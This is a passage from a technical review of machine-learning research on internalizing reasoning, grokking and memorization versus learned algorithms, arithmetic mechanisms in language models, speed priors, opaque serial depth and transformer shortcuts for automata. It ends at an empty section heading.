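Removing the written steps works less well on more varied problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Deng and colleagues found that Mistral 7B scored 51% without written steps, up from 38% with ordinary training but below its 68% with written steps. A fixed number of layers also limits how many steps can fit into a forward pass. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) found that a model trained in this way computed intermediate results in successive layers. On five-step problems, it ran out of layers before the last two steps. Removing only some of the written steps can be a good compromise. GPT-2 Small still needed some of them for eleven-digit multiplication, but removing the rest made it four times as fast while keeping its accuracy above 70%.

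*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on newer models that write thousands of tokens before they answer. One copy of a model, the teacher, is given a question and the first part of a worked solution. A second copy, the student, is given only the question. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's on text that the student writes, so the student learns to continue as if it had already worked through the part of the solution it wasn't given.

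With all the reasoning hidden, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored about 92% on GSM8K, compared with the teacher's 94%, and used an eighth of the teacher's tokens. Before this training, the student had scored 86%, also without reasoning. In graph coloring, the task is to color the points of a network so that no two connected points match, and no known method solves it quickly in general. The teacher solved 92% of these problems, but the student with all the reasoning hidden solved only 12%, down from 29% before training. With 30% to 70% of the reasoning hidden, the student solved 96% to 97% and used roughly half to two-thirds of the teacher's tokens.

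Plain fine-tuning on the bare solutions produced a model that worked well only on graphs much like those in training. It colored 89% of new graphs correctly, so it hadn't just memorized colorings, and it wrote only about 70 tokens for each. But its training graphs needed three or four colors, and its accuracy fell to 11% on graphs that needed six. On GSM8K it scored zero because it kept writing until it ran out of tokens. The best partly hidden version made with Kalwar and colleagues' method solved about 80% of one set of six-color graphs, while the teacher solved 45%.

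### Storing reasoning as notes

A developer can also store the results of reasoning as text and leave the weights unchanged. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, gave a coding agent records of a model's attempts at 35 to 50 tasks of one kind. The agent looked for recurring mistakes and wrote 40 to 130 lines of advice, which became part of the model's instructions. For example, one piece of advice for a shop's customer service was to check that a customer had given an email address before trying to look it up. The model, GPT-5.4-mini, then worked on new tasks with its reasoning mode turned off.

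| Task | No reasoning | Reasoning | Notes, no reasoning | Tokens with reasoning | Tokens with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | 57% | 71% | 79% | 3,723 | 832 |
| Spreadsheets | 45% | 61% | 56% | 3,291 | 831 |
| Telecom support | 19% | 45% | 33% | 2,143 | 597 |
| Retail support | 33% | 35% | 41% | 1,615 | 565 |

Writing the notes cost between $1.28 and $2.44 per kind of task. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the telecom notes would save as much money as they cost to write after about 320 conversations, not counting the cost of the recorded attempts.

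The notes helped most where the model kept making the same mistake. In the household game, it would put a tomato in the microwave without first cooling it, as the task required, then look around until it ran out of turns. The notes included instructions to cool the object as a separate action and to stop repeating actions that changed nothing. With the notes, the model skipped steps like cooling in about 12% of the tasks that required them, down from 36%, and the rate of getting stuck in a loop fell from 29% to 5%. Telecom support depends more on the details of each customer's account and phone, and there the notes recovered only 55% of the benefit of reasoning. In retail, the notes beat reasoning by only about two tasks out of 40, so that result is weaker than it looks. With a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, the retail notes lowered the score by four points.

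The recorded attempts behind these results contained no reasoning, but the agent worked out most of the rules by seeing which actions had failed and comparing many attempts. Singh and colleagues describe this as a wide search done once, in contrast to the deep search a reasoning model repeats on every task.

Related methods differ mainly in what they store. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) turns reasoning about programming problems into advice. It reports 56% fewer output tokens on average, but also a loss of accuracy that varies sharply between two model families. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) stores short "skill cards" and retrieves a few for each question, so the model doesn't have to read advice about every kind of problem.

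### Preparing before the question arrives

All these methods prepare for a whole class of questions, but a model can also prepare for questions about one document, software project or conversation. In *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025), a model studies such a context while it would otherwise be idle and writes down inferences that may help later. When a question arrives, the model reads these notes and needs less reasoning to answer it.

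One test problem describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. Before seeing the question, a model can work out that the player to move loses exactly when the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by 5. The question is how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let Bob win. Having already found the rule, the model only has to count these sizes, which gives 809.

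Lin and colleagues built such tests by splitting existing mathematics problems into a context and a question. With preparation, models needed about a fifth as many tokens at question time to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on school-level problems and 18% on competition problems. But preparation made models slightly less accurate on the school-level problems when they had plenty of tokens for answering, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material.

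With ten questions about each context, preparation cut the average weighted number of tokens per question by a factor of 2.5. The weighting counts a token written at question time as ten tokens written in advance, because users are waiting for the answer. The benefit depends heavily on this assumption. If preparation takes ten times as many tokens as one ordinary answer and cuts each later answer to a fifth of its length, it reduces the weighted total from the second question onward. With all tokens counted equally, the same preparation reduces the total only from the thirteenth question.

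Preparation helps most when the context makes the question easy to predict. Lin and colleagues had another language model estimate how probable each question was given its context, sorted the questions into five groups by that estimate, and found that preparation helped more in the more predictable groups. Predictable questions also tended to be simpler, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate predictability. In a more realistic test, a coding agent explored a software project before receiving its task. It needed up to about a third fewer tokens when its budget was small, but an agent without preparation did better when the budget was large. The test checked only whether the agent edited the right files, not whether the code worked.

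Follow-up work tries to improve the guesses. The agents in *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) predict what a user will need next and choose which of those needs are worth preparing for. The 200 test scenarios contain predictable chains of needs, so they favor the method. *IdleSpec* (2026) uses much shorter idle periods. While an agent waits for the result of an action, it drafts several plans for the next step, which it can discard if none fits the result.

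If nobody can predict what questions a summary will be used to answer, it has to preserve almost everything in the original. Badger (2026) makes this argument in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* about replacing stretches of text with compact numerical summaries, which take more computation to train but would greatly reduce the computation needed for later processing. Summaries from a model trained only to predict the next token retained very little. A second network used to reconstruct 512-token passages from them got about 5% of the tokens right, hardly more than with an untrained model. With summaries from a model trained specifically to reproduce its input, up to 92% of the tokens were right.

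## When neural networks memorize and when they learn an algorithm

The weights of a trained network can hold a list of answers, a procedure for working them out, or a mixture of the two. Small networks that learn arithmetic show most clearly how training produces one or the other, because researchers know every right answer and can analyze the whole network.

### From a table to an algorithm

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that a network can learn a rule long after it has memorized its training data. They used small tasks such as modular arithmetic. In addition modulo 113, for example, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In some runs, a network answered the training questions correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, it got the new ones right too. They called this grokking, and found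 that networks with smaller training sets needed more training before it happened.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,800 (30%) of the 12,769 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112, and tested it on the rest. It soon fitted the training pairs, but test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

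The final network adds by rotation. On a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, turning by 100 marks and then by 50 more ends at mark 37, because a full turn drops out. The network represents each number *a* by the sine and cosine of the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It combines the sines and cosines of *a* and *b* into those of *a* + *b* with the trigonometric identities taught in school. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of

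cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

which equals 1 when *c* is right and is smaller otherwise. One frequency isn't enough to separate the answers clearly. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

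This algorithm still depends on a small table. The network has to store a sine and a cosine for each of the 113 numbers at five frequencies, which makes 1,130 values. It needs about as many again to read off the answer. From these it can compute all 12,769 answers.

Nanda and colleagues checked their account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else reduced it by 70%, so the other parts had been making the predictions slightly worse.

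The same deletions show when the change took place. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network fitted the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it was replacing the table with the algorithm. Deleting the frequencies made its answers on the training pairs worse and worse over this period, although its ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. Test performance improved suddenly only later, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the remains of the table disappeared.

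Other tasks and training settings lead to other algorithms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer learns modular multiplication by turning it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network adds the exponents, again by rotation. Earlier researchers missed this because they looked for waves in the numbers instead of the exponents. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism even for modular addition.

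### Why large training sets favor the algorithm

The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or some other regularizer. Weight decay adds a term to the loss that is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking by comparing how much weight a table and an algorithm need.

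A network that already answers every training question correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident, which means raising the score, or logit, of the right answer relative to the wrong ones. This normally takes larger weights, but weight decay shrinks them. If one mechanism in the network uses smaller weights than another to produce the same logits, training can reduce the loss by strengthening the first and weakening the second. Varma and colleagues call the mechanism with smaller weights more efficient.

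Now suppose that the trainer adds one example to a training set of *D* examples. An algorithm for addition already gives the right answer, so its weights can stay the same. A table has no entry for the new pair and needs more weight to store one. In the simplest case, a table needs squared weights of *s* for each example and the algorithm needs *G* in total, at equal logits. If α is the strength of weight decay, the penalties are

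table: α × *s* × *D*

algorithm: α × *G*

These are equal when *D* = *G*/*s*, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Training should produce a table below that size and the algorithm above it. The argument holds even if the table's penalty rises nonlinearly, as long as it keeps rising. Since α cancels, stronger weight decay should not change the critical size, although it may make the switch happen earlier in training.

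Explaining the delay also requires assuming that networks learn the table faster than the algorithm. Varma and colleagues built a small simulation that contained both solutions and let training adjust only their strengths. The delay vanished when both could grow at the same speed. The simulated network never switched to the algorithm if the algorithm needed more weight than the table.

They then tested the theory on real networks by measuring how large the weights had to be for a table and for the algorithm. For the table, they trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorized. For the algorithm, they used large training sets and checked that the trigonometric method produced nearly all of the output. At equal logits, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, while the networks using the algorithm did not. Individual runs varied a lot, and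 the most efficient tables needed smaller weights than some versions of the algorithm.

The theory also predicts that a network can go back to memorizing. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs, then continued training them on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, even though the networks had already learned the rule. The subset size at which this happened was almost the same for every strength of weight decay, as the cancellation of α implies, and the pattern recurred on other tasks.

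Near the critical size, neither solution should have much advantage over the other. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with a mixture of the two, and one of these answered 83% of test questions correctly.

Weight decay acts more like a penalty on description length than on running time, since every answer a network memorizes makes the penalty larger. Kt cost rules out tables on an endless sequence for a similar reason. A penalty on steps or depth would be equal for the table and the algorithm, because both use one forward pass through the same layer, with the same number of multiplications. Grokking therefore shows that a penalty on storage can lead a network to replace a table with an algorithm, but it is no evidence that a penalty on computation would do the same. Where a lookup takes fewer steps than the algorithm, a penalty on computation would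 favor the table.

### Speed of learning and other revisions

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the importance of data and weight decay. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained 384 small networks on modular addition and division. Doubling the share of pairs used for training made the networks generalize about four times as fast. Doubling the strength of weight decay made them generalize about 1.6 times as fast, and doubling their width only about 1.2 times as fast. In all 14 runs where Kataria tracked the weights through a substantial delay between memorization and generalization, the weights shrank during that delay, typically to 42% of their earlier size.

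Nearly all the networks generalized when weight decay was 1.0 or more, but fewer than 60% did when it was 0.1. Kataria conjectures that weak weight decay keeps the table stable no matter how long training lasts, which would contradict Varma and colleagues' theory. But no run lasted more than 150,000 steps, so the networks that didn't generalize may have needed more training.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found that five networks of equal width generalized when their weights had shrunk to about the same size. Changing the activation function, which determines how each neuron responds to its input, affected how quickly the weights reached that size but not the size itself.

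Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) argue in *When Data Falls Short* that a network can generalize without its weights shrinking. They trained a student network on addition modulo 107, using a teacher network that had already learned addition modulo 113. Part of the student's loss measured how far its output probabilities were from the teacher's. The student generalized from 20% of the number pairs without weight decay, even as its weights kept growing. A network trained the ordinary way on the same share of the data did not generalize.

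This shows that a network can learn the algorithm without weight decay, the pressure to shrink its weights, if a teacher gives it enough help. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because without a teacher the networks generalized from 30% of the pairs only with weight decay, at least within 15,000 iterations. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it is slower and harder to produce. They suspect that gradient descent itself tends somewhat toward efficient solutions.

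The two groups also seem to disagree about the critical dataset size. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi put it at about 25% of all pairs, because they saw no generalization below that. Varma and colleagues looked for mixed solutions at 12% to 16%, which they considered slightly above the critical size, and many of those networks eventually generalized completely. Training time probably explains the difference. Networks near the critical size can take millions of epochs to generalize, while Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi stopped after at most 30,000 iterations. A network that still has a table when training stops may therefore have had enough data to learn the algorithm but too little training.

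The algorithm that the modulo-113 network learned works for pairs of numbers that never appeared in training, but the number 113 is built into its angles, so a new modulus requires new weights. When Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi continued training the network on modulo-107 problems, it learned the new task quickly, without the usual delay, but immediately lost the old one.

Some neural networks learn a rule without first memorizing their training data, even when they have room to store it. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this with two-layer transformers on modular division. For the modulus 113, half of all valid pairs make a training set of 6,328 examples. Storing the answers takes about 43,000 bits, and Song and Ye estimate that a network of this kind needs about 55,000 parameters to hold them. Networks well above that size learned to divide without memorizing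 the answers first.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing and learning the rule. To time the memorizing, they trained the same networks on random answers. The number of epochs it took depended almost entirely on how full the network was, and followed the formula

epochs to memorize ≈ 12 × e^(11.1*f*)

where *f* is the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. With half the capacity filled, memorizing takes about 3,100 epochs. With a tenth filled, it takes about 37. Learning the rule also becomes faster in larger networks, but not by nearly as much. A small network therefore finds the rule first, while a large one memorizes first and switches later.

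For each of ten moduli, they found the network size at which memorizing and learning the rule took equally long. Ranking the moduli by this size gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which consistent grokking began, although grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller. Larger moduli have more pairs to memorize, so the formulas also predict that above a modulus of about 168, networks of every size will sometimes learn the rule without a delay. In tests, the delay still occurred consistently in five cases above that number, the highest at 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199.

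Whether a network memorizes or uses an algorithm depends on when training stops. Early in training, it uses the solution it can learn faster, but weight decay later favors the one that needs smaller weights.

### How much a network can memorize

Song and Ye took their method of measuring capacity from *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), in which Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on random text. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token contains 11 bits and a string 704. Random text has no rule to learn, so a model can predict a string better than chance only by storing information about it. If someone with a trained model's predictions still needs 200 bits to specify a string, the model has stored the other 504.

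Adding these savings over all the strings gives the total that a model has memorized. With few strings, the models memorized everything. As the number of strings grew, the total rose and then stopped at a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings. Across models, the ceiling averaged about 3.5 bits per parameter when each parameter was a 16-bit number, and 3.8 when it was a 32-bit number, so doubling the precision of the weights added little storage. Morris and colleagues estimate 3.6 bits per parameter overall, which is strictly a minimum because better training might fit more into the same weights.

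At that rate, a network would need about 5.6 million parameters to store the million-entry multiplication grid for numbers up to 1,000, which takes 20 million bits. But the rate varies with the network and the task. Song and Ye measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in networks that had to produce a single answer to each question.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary web text, which does have patterns to learn. They counted information about a passage as memorized only if the model had stored it and a much better-informed model could not predict it. When the training set was small, the models mostly memorized it. The models did worse on new text as the information in the training set approached their capacity, and improved quickly once it exceeded that capacity. One explanation is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to store what the passages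 have in common.

The models trained on the largest datasets could still complete some training passages word for word when given the first half, but they completed unseen passages just as often. Morris and colleagues conclude that these successes came from general knowledge of the language, not from stored copies. Correctly completing a training passage is therefore poor evidence of memorization without a comparison to unseen passages. Commercial language models are trained on far more text than they could store. By the same estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while the training text of one such model takes up about 7 terabytes.

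A model continues to memorize after it starts to learn rules. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, count a string as memorized only if a model predicts it better after training on it than it ever could by learning from the other strings. They trained 18 language models on artificial languages with known grammars. The models memorized different strings at different times, and had already memorized some when they performed best on new strings. Stopping training early enough to prevent all memorization would therefore have kept the models from learning the grammar as well as they could. The researchers reduced memorization, and often improved learning, by training less often on strings that a model already predicted well.

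### Arithmetic in language models

A general language model sees far less arithmetic than a network trained on nothing else, and researchers disagree about whether it learns an algorithm.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, including Llama3-8B. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. Only about 200 neurons (around 1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were necessary for a given operation such as addition.

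Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. On the problem 226 − 68, for example, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all answers in that range. If another neuron favored answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get support from both. Further neurons could narrow the choice to 158. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as following rules of this kind and called the whole collection a "bag of heuristics", which they consider neither an algorithm nor a memorized table.

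They also examined the models at earlier points in training and found the same sort of rules, gradually approaching their final form. They found no sign that the models had first used a table and later replaced it with a better method, so this learning doesn't resemble grokking.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a newer version of Llama. They found that the models represent a number by its position along a straight line and on four dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. Together, these positions form a shape like a helix. To add 37 and 45, a model can turn the ten-mark dial 5 marks past 7, which gives a final digit of 2, and turn the hundred-mark dial from 37 to 82. In GPT-J, layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 form the sum, and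 layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

As a test, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's internal representation of a number with the nearest point on the fitted helix. This preserved most of the information the model used for addition. Deleting the helix did about as much damage as deleting the entire representation. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5 and division by 5 with the remainder dropped, so the model probably also represents numbers in other ways.

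In both accounts, the middle and later layers produce the answer without a complete table of answers. The accounts may also describe some of the same neurons. A neuron that favors answers ending in 8 could be an independent rule, or it could be the part of the network that reads one mark on a ten-mark dial. The accounts disagree about whether the neurons carry out one method that works for any pair of numbers or contribute separate rules that happen to cover the common cases.

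Testing problems outside the usual range would help decide between the two accounts, but both studies mostly used numbers short enough for the model to read as a single token, and they traced the mechanism only on problems the model answered correctly. The available evidence suggests that the method has limits. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so its procedure for two-digit numbers may not work for larger ones. GPT-J also got only 80.5% of two-digit additions right, and Pythia 77.2%. An exact algorithm would get them all right, so these models' version of the method must be imprecise or incomplete. Llama3.1-8B got 98% right. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may add differently.

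Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied the weights instead of the neurons. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly in a given direction. Average curvature is high for directions that many texts depend on and low for a direction that matters for only one memorized passage, because changing that direction has no effect on most other text. Removing the low-curvature directions from language models made them recite much less memorized text. The models also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but they largely kept their logical reasoning and their ability to find facts in a text they were given.

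Arithmetic therefore seems to depend on weights that the model uses for little else. Those weights could hold a bag of heuristics or a single algorithm for addition. Sums are rare in ordinary text, so even an exact algorithm would have low average curvature if nothing else used it. The experiment thus doesn't show whether the weights contain stored answers or a procedure. It does suggest that penalizing storage too broadly is risky, because a method that removes memorized passages can also remove useful skills.

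### Double descent

*Musings on the Speed Prior* uses another finding about memorization to argue that penalties on running time lead to poor generalization. When researchers train increasingly large networks on the same data, the error on new data often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes at about the size where a network is just large enough to fit every training example.

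In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger reasons that larger networks take more computation, so the fastest model that fits the data is the smallest one. That would be the network at the peak, where test error is highest.

A commenter objected that these experiments vary a network's width but not its depth. Networks of the same depth take about the same time to run, whatever their width, because the extra operations can happen in parallel. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of multiplications between layers but leaves the number of serial steps unchanged. The objection therefore holds for a penalty on depth, which these experiments don't test, but double descent could still be evidence against a penalty on circuit size or total operations.

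Hubinger similarly concedes in the essay that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so a strong penalty on depth need not hurt performance. He notes that accepting this argument means giving up speed priors that measure total computation, which are half of the possible ones. The argument also has limits, since deeper chess networks generally solved more puzzles than shallower ones with the same number of parameters.

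Even for penalties on size, the argument assumes that the chosen model must fit the training data perfectly. A penalty in the loss normally allows some errors in exchange for a smaller model, so it could select a network smaller than the one at the peak. The experiments also compare networks after ordinary training, which doesn't search for the smallest or fastest solution each network could contain.

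The argument is weakest when the data follow an exact rule. For several of the moduli that Song and Ye studied, the smallest networks to get nearly all the training and test questions right had slightly fewer parameters than they would have needed to memorize the training set, so choosing the smallest network that fitted the data would have selected one that had learned to divide. Ordinary text, by contrast, contains names, dates and turns of phrase that no rule predicts. A network must store these to fit them all, and the smallest network that does so has little room for anything else.

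## Shortcuts in networks with a fixed number of layers

Ordinary training does not reward a neural network for finishing early. The loss measures errors and sometimes the size of the weights, and every question passes through the same layers whether it needs two serial steps or twenty. The number of layers therefore limits serial computation without penalizing its use. A network with 60 layers gains nothing by leaving half of them idle, and it can't add a 61st by accepting lower accuracy. This is equivalent to a penalty that is zero for each step up to the limit and infinite for the next one.

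Training therefore doesn't directly favor storing a result that the network has enough layers to compute. When a task needs more serial steps than the layers allow, a network that can't write out its reasoning must use a method with fewer steps, store some of the results, or get some answers wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define this limit as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as written reasoning. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives the approximation

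depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ *w* + log₂ *n* + 17)

Here *w* is the number of values that represent each token between layers, *n* is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms round up. A model with 60 layers and 8,192 values per token, reading 131,072 tokens, can do about 5,160 small operations in a row. Doubling *w* adds only 240, so widening a network lets it store much more but adds few sequential operations. Depth has also grown slowly. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in ordinary text can do more than 17,000 operations in a row.

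### Composing steps in pairs

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied shortcuts using finite automata, which have a fixed set of states and move between them as they read inputs. The new state depends only on the previous state and the current input:

new state = δ(old state, input)

The obvious method uses one layer for each input. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of inputs.

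Suppose a ball is under one of three cups. Input A swaps the first and second cups, and input B swaps the second and third. Each input amounts to a small table that gives the ball's new position for each old one. A is 213, because a ball in position 1 moves to 2, a ball in position 2 moves to 1, and a ball in position 3 stays there. B is 132. To combine A with a B that follows it, we look up each result of A in B. Position 1 goes to 2 and then to 3, position 2 goes to 1 and stays there, and position 3 stays and then goes to 2, so the table for the pair is 312. Eight inputs take three rounds:

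| Stage | Tables |
|---|---|
| Inputs A B A B A A B A | 213, 132, 213, 132, 213, 213, 132, 213 |
| After round 1 | 312, 312, 123, 231 |
| After round 2 | 231, 231 |
| After round 3 | 312 |

A ball that starts in position 1 therefore ends in position 3. All the combinations in a round can happen at once, so 100 inputs take seven rounds and a million take 20. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can do this for every finite automaton, and that the width needed grows at most with the square of the number of states.

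Following the ball takes eight lookups, while the shortcut takes 21 to combine the tables and one more to read off the answer. A penalty on total steps would therefore favor following the ball, while a penalty on depth would favor the shortcut.

A transformer can simulate some automata with a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. The lamp with a switch takes just one layer. Attention, the part of the layer that gathers information from other positions, can count all the flips at once, and the rest of the layer works out whether the count is odd. Simulating a robot that moves left and right along a corridor with a wall at each end takes two layers, given a small change to the architecture, because only the moves since the robot last reached a wall matter.

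A theorem that Krohn and Rhodes published in 1965 shows how to split complicated automata into simpler parts. Liu and colleagues proved that if all the parts are counters or memory cells that an input can reset, the number of layers needed depends on the number of states but not on the length of the sequence. The width needed, however, may grow exponentially or faster with the number of states. The automaton for tracking three or four cups has only parts of these kinds, but the one for five cups does not. No network with a fixed number of layers and reasonable width can track five cups at every sequence length unless small constant-depth circuits with majority-vote gates can do everything that small circuits of logarithmic depth can, which complexity theorists doubt.

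### What training finds

These proofs show that shortcuts exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. The table gives the share of states that the best of 20 runs got right on new sequences. For the cups, the network had to track the whole arrangement, not just one ball.

| Task | 3 layers | 8 layers | 13 layers |
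|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Corridor with nine positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three cups | 47.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Four cups | 22.0% | 72.5% | 99.9% |
| Five cups | 14.6% | 51.8% | 99.3% |

With 13 layers for 100 steps, the networks can't have been updating the state one input at a time. But the four-cup task took about as many layers as the five-cup task, although only the five-cup task should need more layers as sequences grow. Sequences of 100 steps are too short to test that difference, since seven rounds of pairing would be enough for either task. Training was also unreliable. With two layers, the best run on the lamp task scored 99.8%, while the median run scored 83.0%.

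The networks can't have stored a complete table of answers either, because they were trained on at most a million of the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences. Smaller tables are harder to rule out. A ten-layer network could handle ten inputs in each layer by storing the effect of every possible run of ten, which is 1,024 runs if there are only two kinds of input. Liu and colleagues left such solutions out of their theory because the tables grow too fast with length, but the tables for 100 inputs would fit in the network. There is some direct evidence that the trained network used an algorithm for the corridor, because parts of it attended to the most recent visits to a wall, as in the proof.

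### Where the shortcuts break

In another test, Liu and colleagues trained networks on the lamp task, using sequences of 40 inputs, each equally likely to flip the switch or leave it alone. Accuracy fell when they made flips rarer or more common, and fell sharply on sequences longer than 40 inputs.

The likely cause is the step from a count to its parity. A network without a built-in way to represent repeating patterns has to learn separately that 19 is odd, 20 is even and 21 is odd. Fewer than one training sequence in a billion has two or fewer flips across its 40 inputs, so the network gets almost no practice with such sequences. It does see low counts near the beginning of sequences, and randomly shifting the positions during training made it much more accurate on low counts. Accuracy was lowest for the counts that were rare in training, which fits this explanation.

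This shortcut combines a good parallel algorithm for counting with a small stored table, and its failures come from the table. The method of pairs, by contrast, stores only what each single input does, so a network that learned it exactly would handle any mixture of inputs, up to the length its layers allow. Testing on new sequences of the usual kind would reveal that a network relied on a full table of answers, but it can miss gaps in a table of counts.

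Liu and colleagues fixed the failure by making the network work step by step. During training, they placed the correct state after each input, so the network only had to predict the next state from the last one. At test time, the network generated these states itself. A network trained this way can still use the shortcut instead of the written states, so they also biased attention toward recent positions. With both changes, accuracy stayed perfect on unusual mixtures of inputs and on longer sequences. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates its state after every input, did equally well without either change. Both networks compute serially, with 40 updates for 40 inputs.

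### A long path as one comparison

A network that uses an automaton shortcut still computes its answer at run time. But training can also do much of a long computation in advance and spread the result through the network's representations, as Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*.

The experiments used graphs in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The model learned every edge in both directions by naming a neighbor of a given node. It also learned to produce the path from the center to a given end node. The hard part is naming the first node after the center, because a model that follows edges must first trace the path all the way back from the end.

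The researchers trained the model to predict only this first node on 75% of the paths and tested it on the others. The training data included every edge of the test paths, but no questions linking their two ends. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with paths of up to ten steps, accuracy was far above chance and in some cases reached 100%. With 50,000 nodes in paths of ten, a random guess is right about once in 5,000 tries. Similar models fail even on tiny graphs when the graph is in the prompt instead of the weights.

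The result is hard to explain if the model stores edges in a lookup table. In such a model, each node *u* has an arbitrary vector Φ(*u*), and a matrix *W* records which nodes are neighbors. The score for moving from *u* to *v* is

Φ(*u*)ᵀ *W* Φ(*v*)

which is high only for neighbors. Finding the first node then takes up to ten lookups in a row, and learning to chain them from the final answer alone should take time exponential in the length of the path. Models did fail at the task when the researchers froze the vectors.

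When the vectors were free to change, training gave nodes on the same path vectors that pointed in similar directions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory. In its simplest form, the score is Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*), which is high for nodes that are close in the graph even if they are not neighbors. The model can find the first node by comparing the end of the path with each of the center's neighbors and choosing the best match, which takes no more serial work for a path of ten steps than for a path of two.

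No training example shows which nodes share a path, so the model computed this during training and stored the result. The stored result covers paths the model was never asked about, but only in that one graph. The same geometry appeared in a model trained only on edges. After further training on first-node questions, that model also did well on unseen paths.

It is unclear why training produces this geometry instead of a table. The models had room for a table, and on small graphs the same setup learned one when the vectors were frozen. The geometry also appeared without weight decay or dropout, two common regularizers. It wasn't easier to learn, since on a tiny graph it took about 100 training steps to form, while a table took two. Its description is also no shorter than the table's. In modular addition, by contrast, weight decay favors the algorithm over a large table.

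Noroozizadeh and colleagues partly explain this with a simpler two-layer model. If we write a graph's edges as a matrix, the matrix's tenth power counts the ten-step routes between nodes. Each multiplication amplifies the strongest patterns in the matrix relative to weaker ones, so a pattern twice as strong as another among single edges is 1,024 times as strong among ten-step routes. Vectors that keep mainly the strongest patterns therefore carry information about distant nodes, and ordinary training of the simple model tends to produce such vectors. It isn't yet known whether the same process explains deep networks. The evidence also comes from artificial graphs, and a geometric memory is approximate, so it might indicate links that don't exist.

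### Two facts in one forward pass

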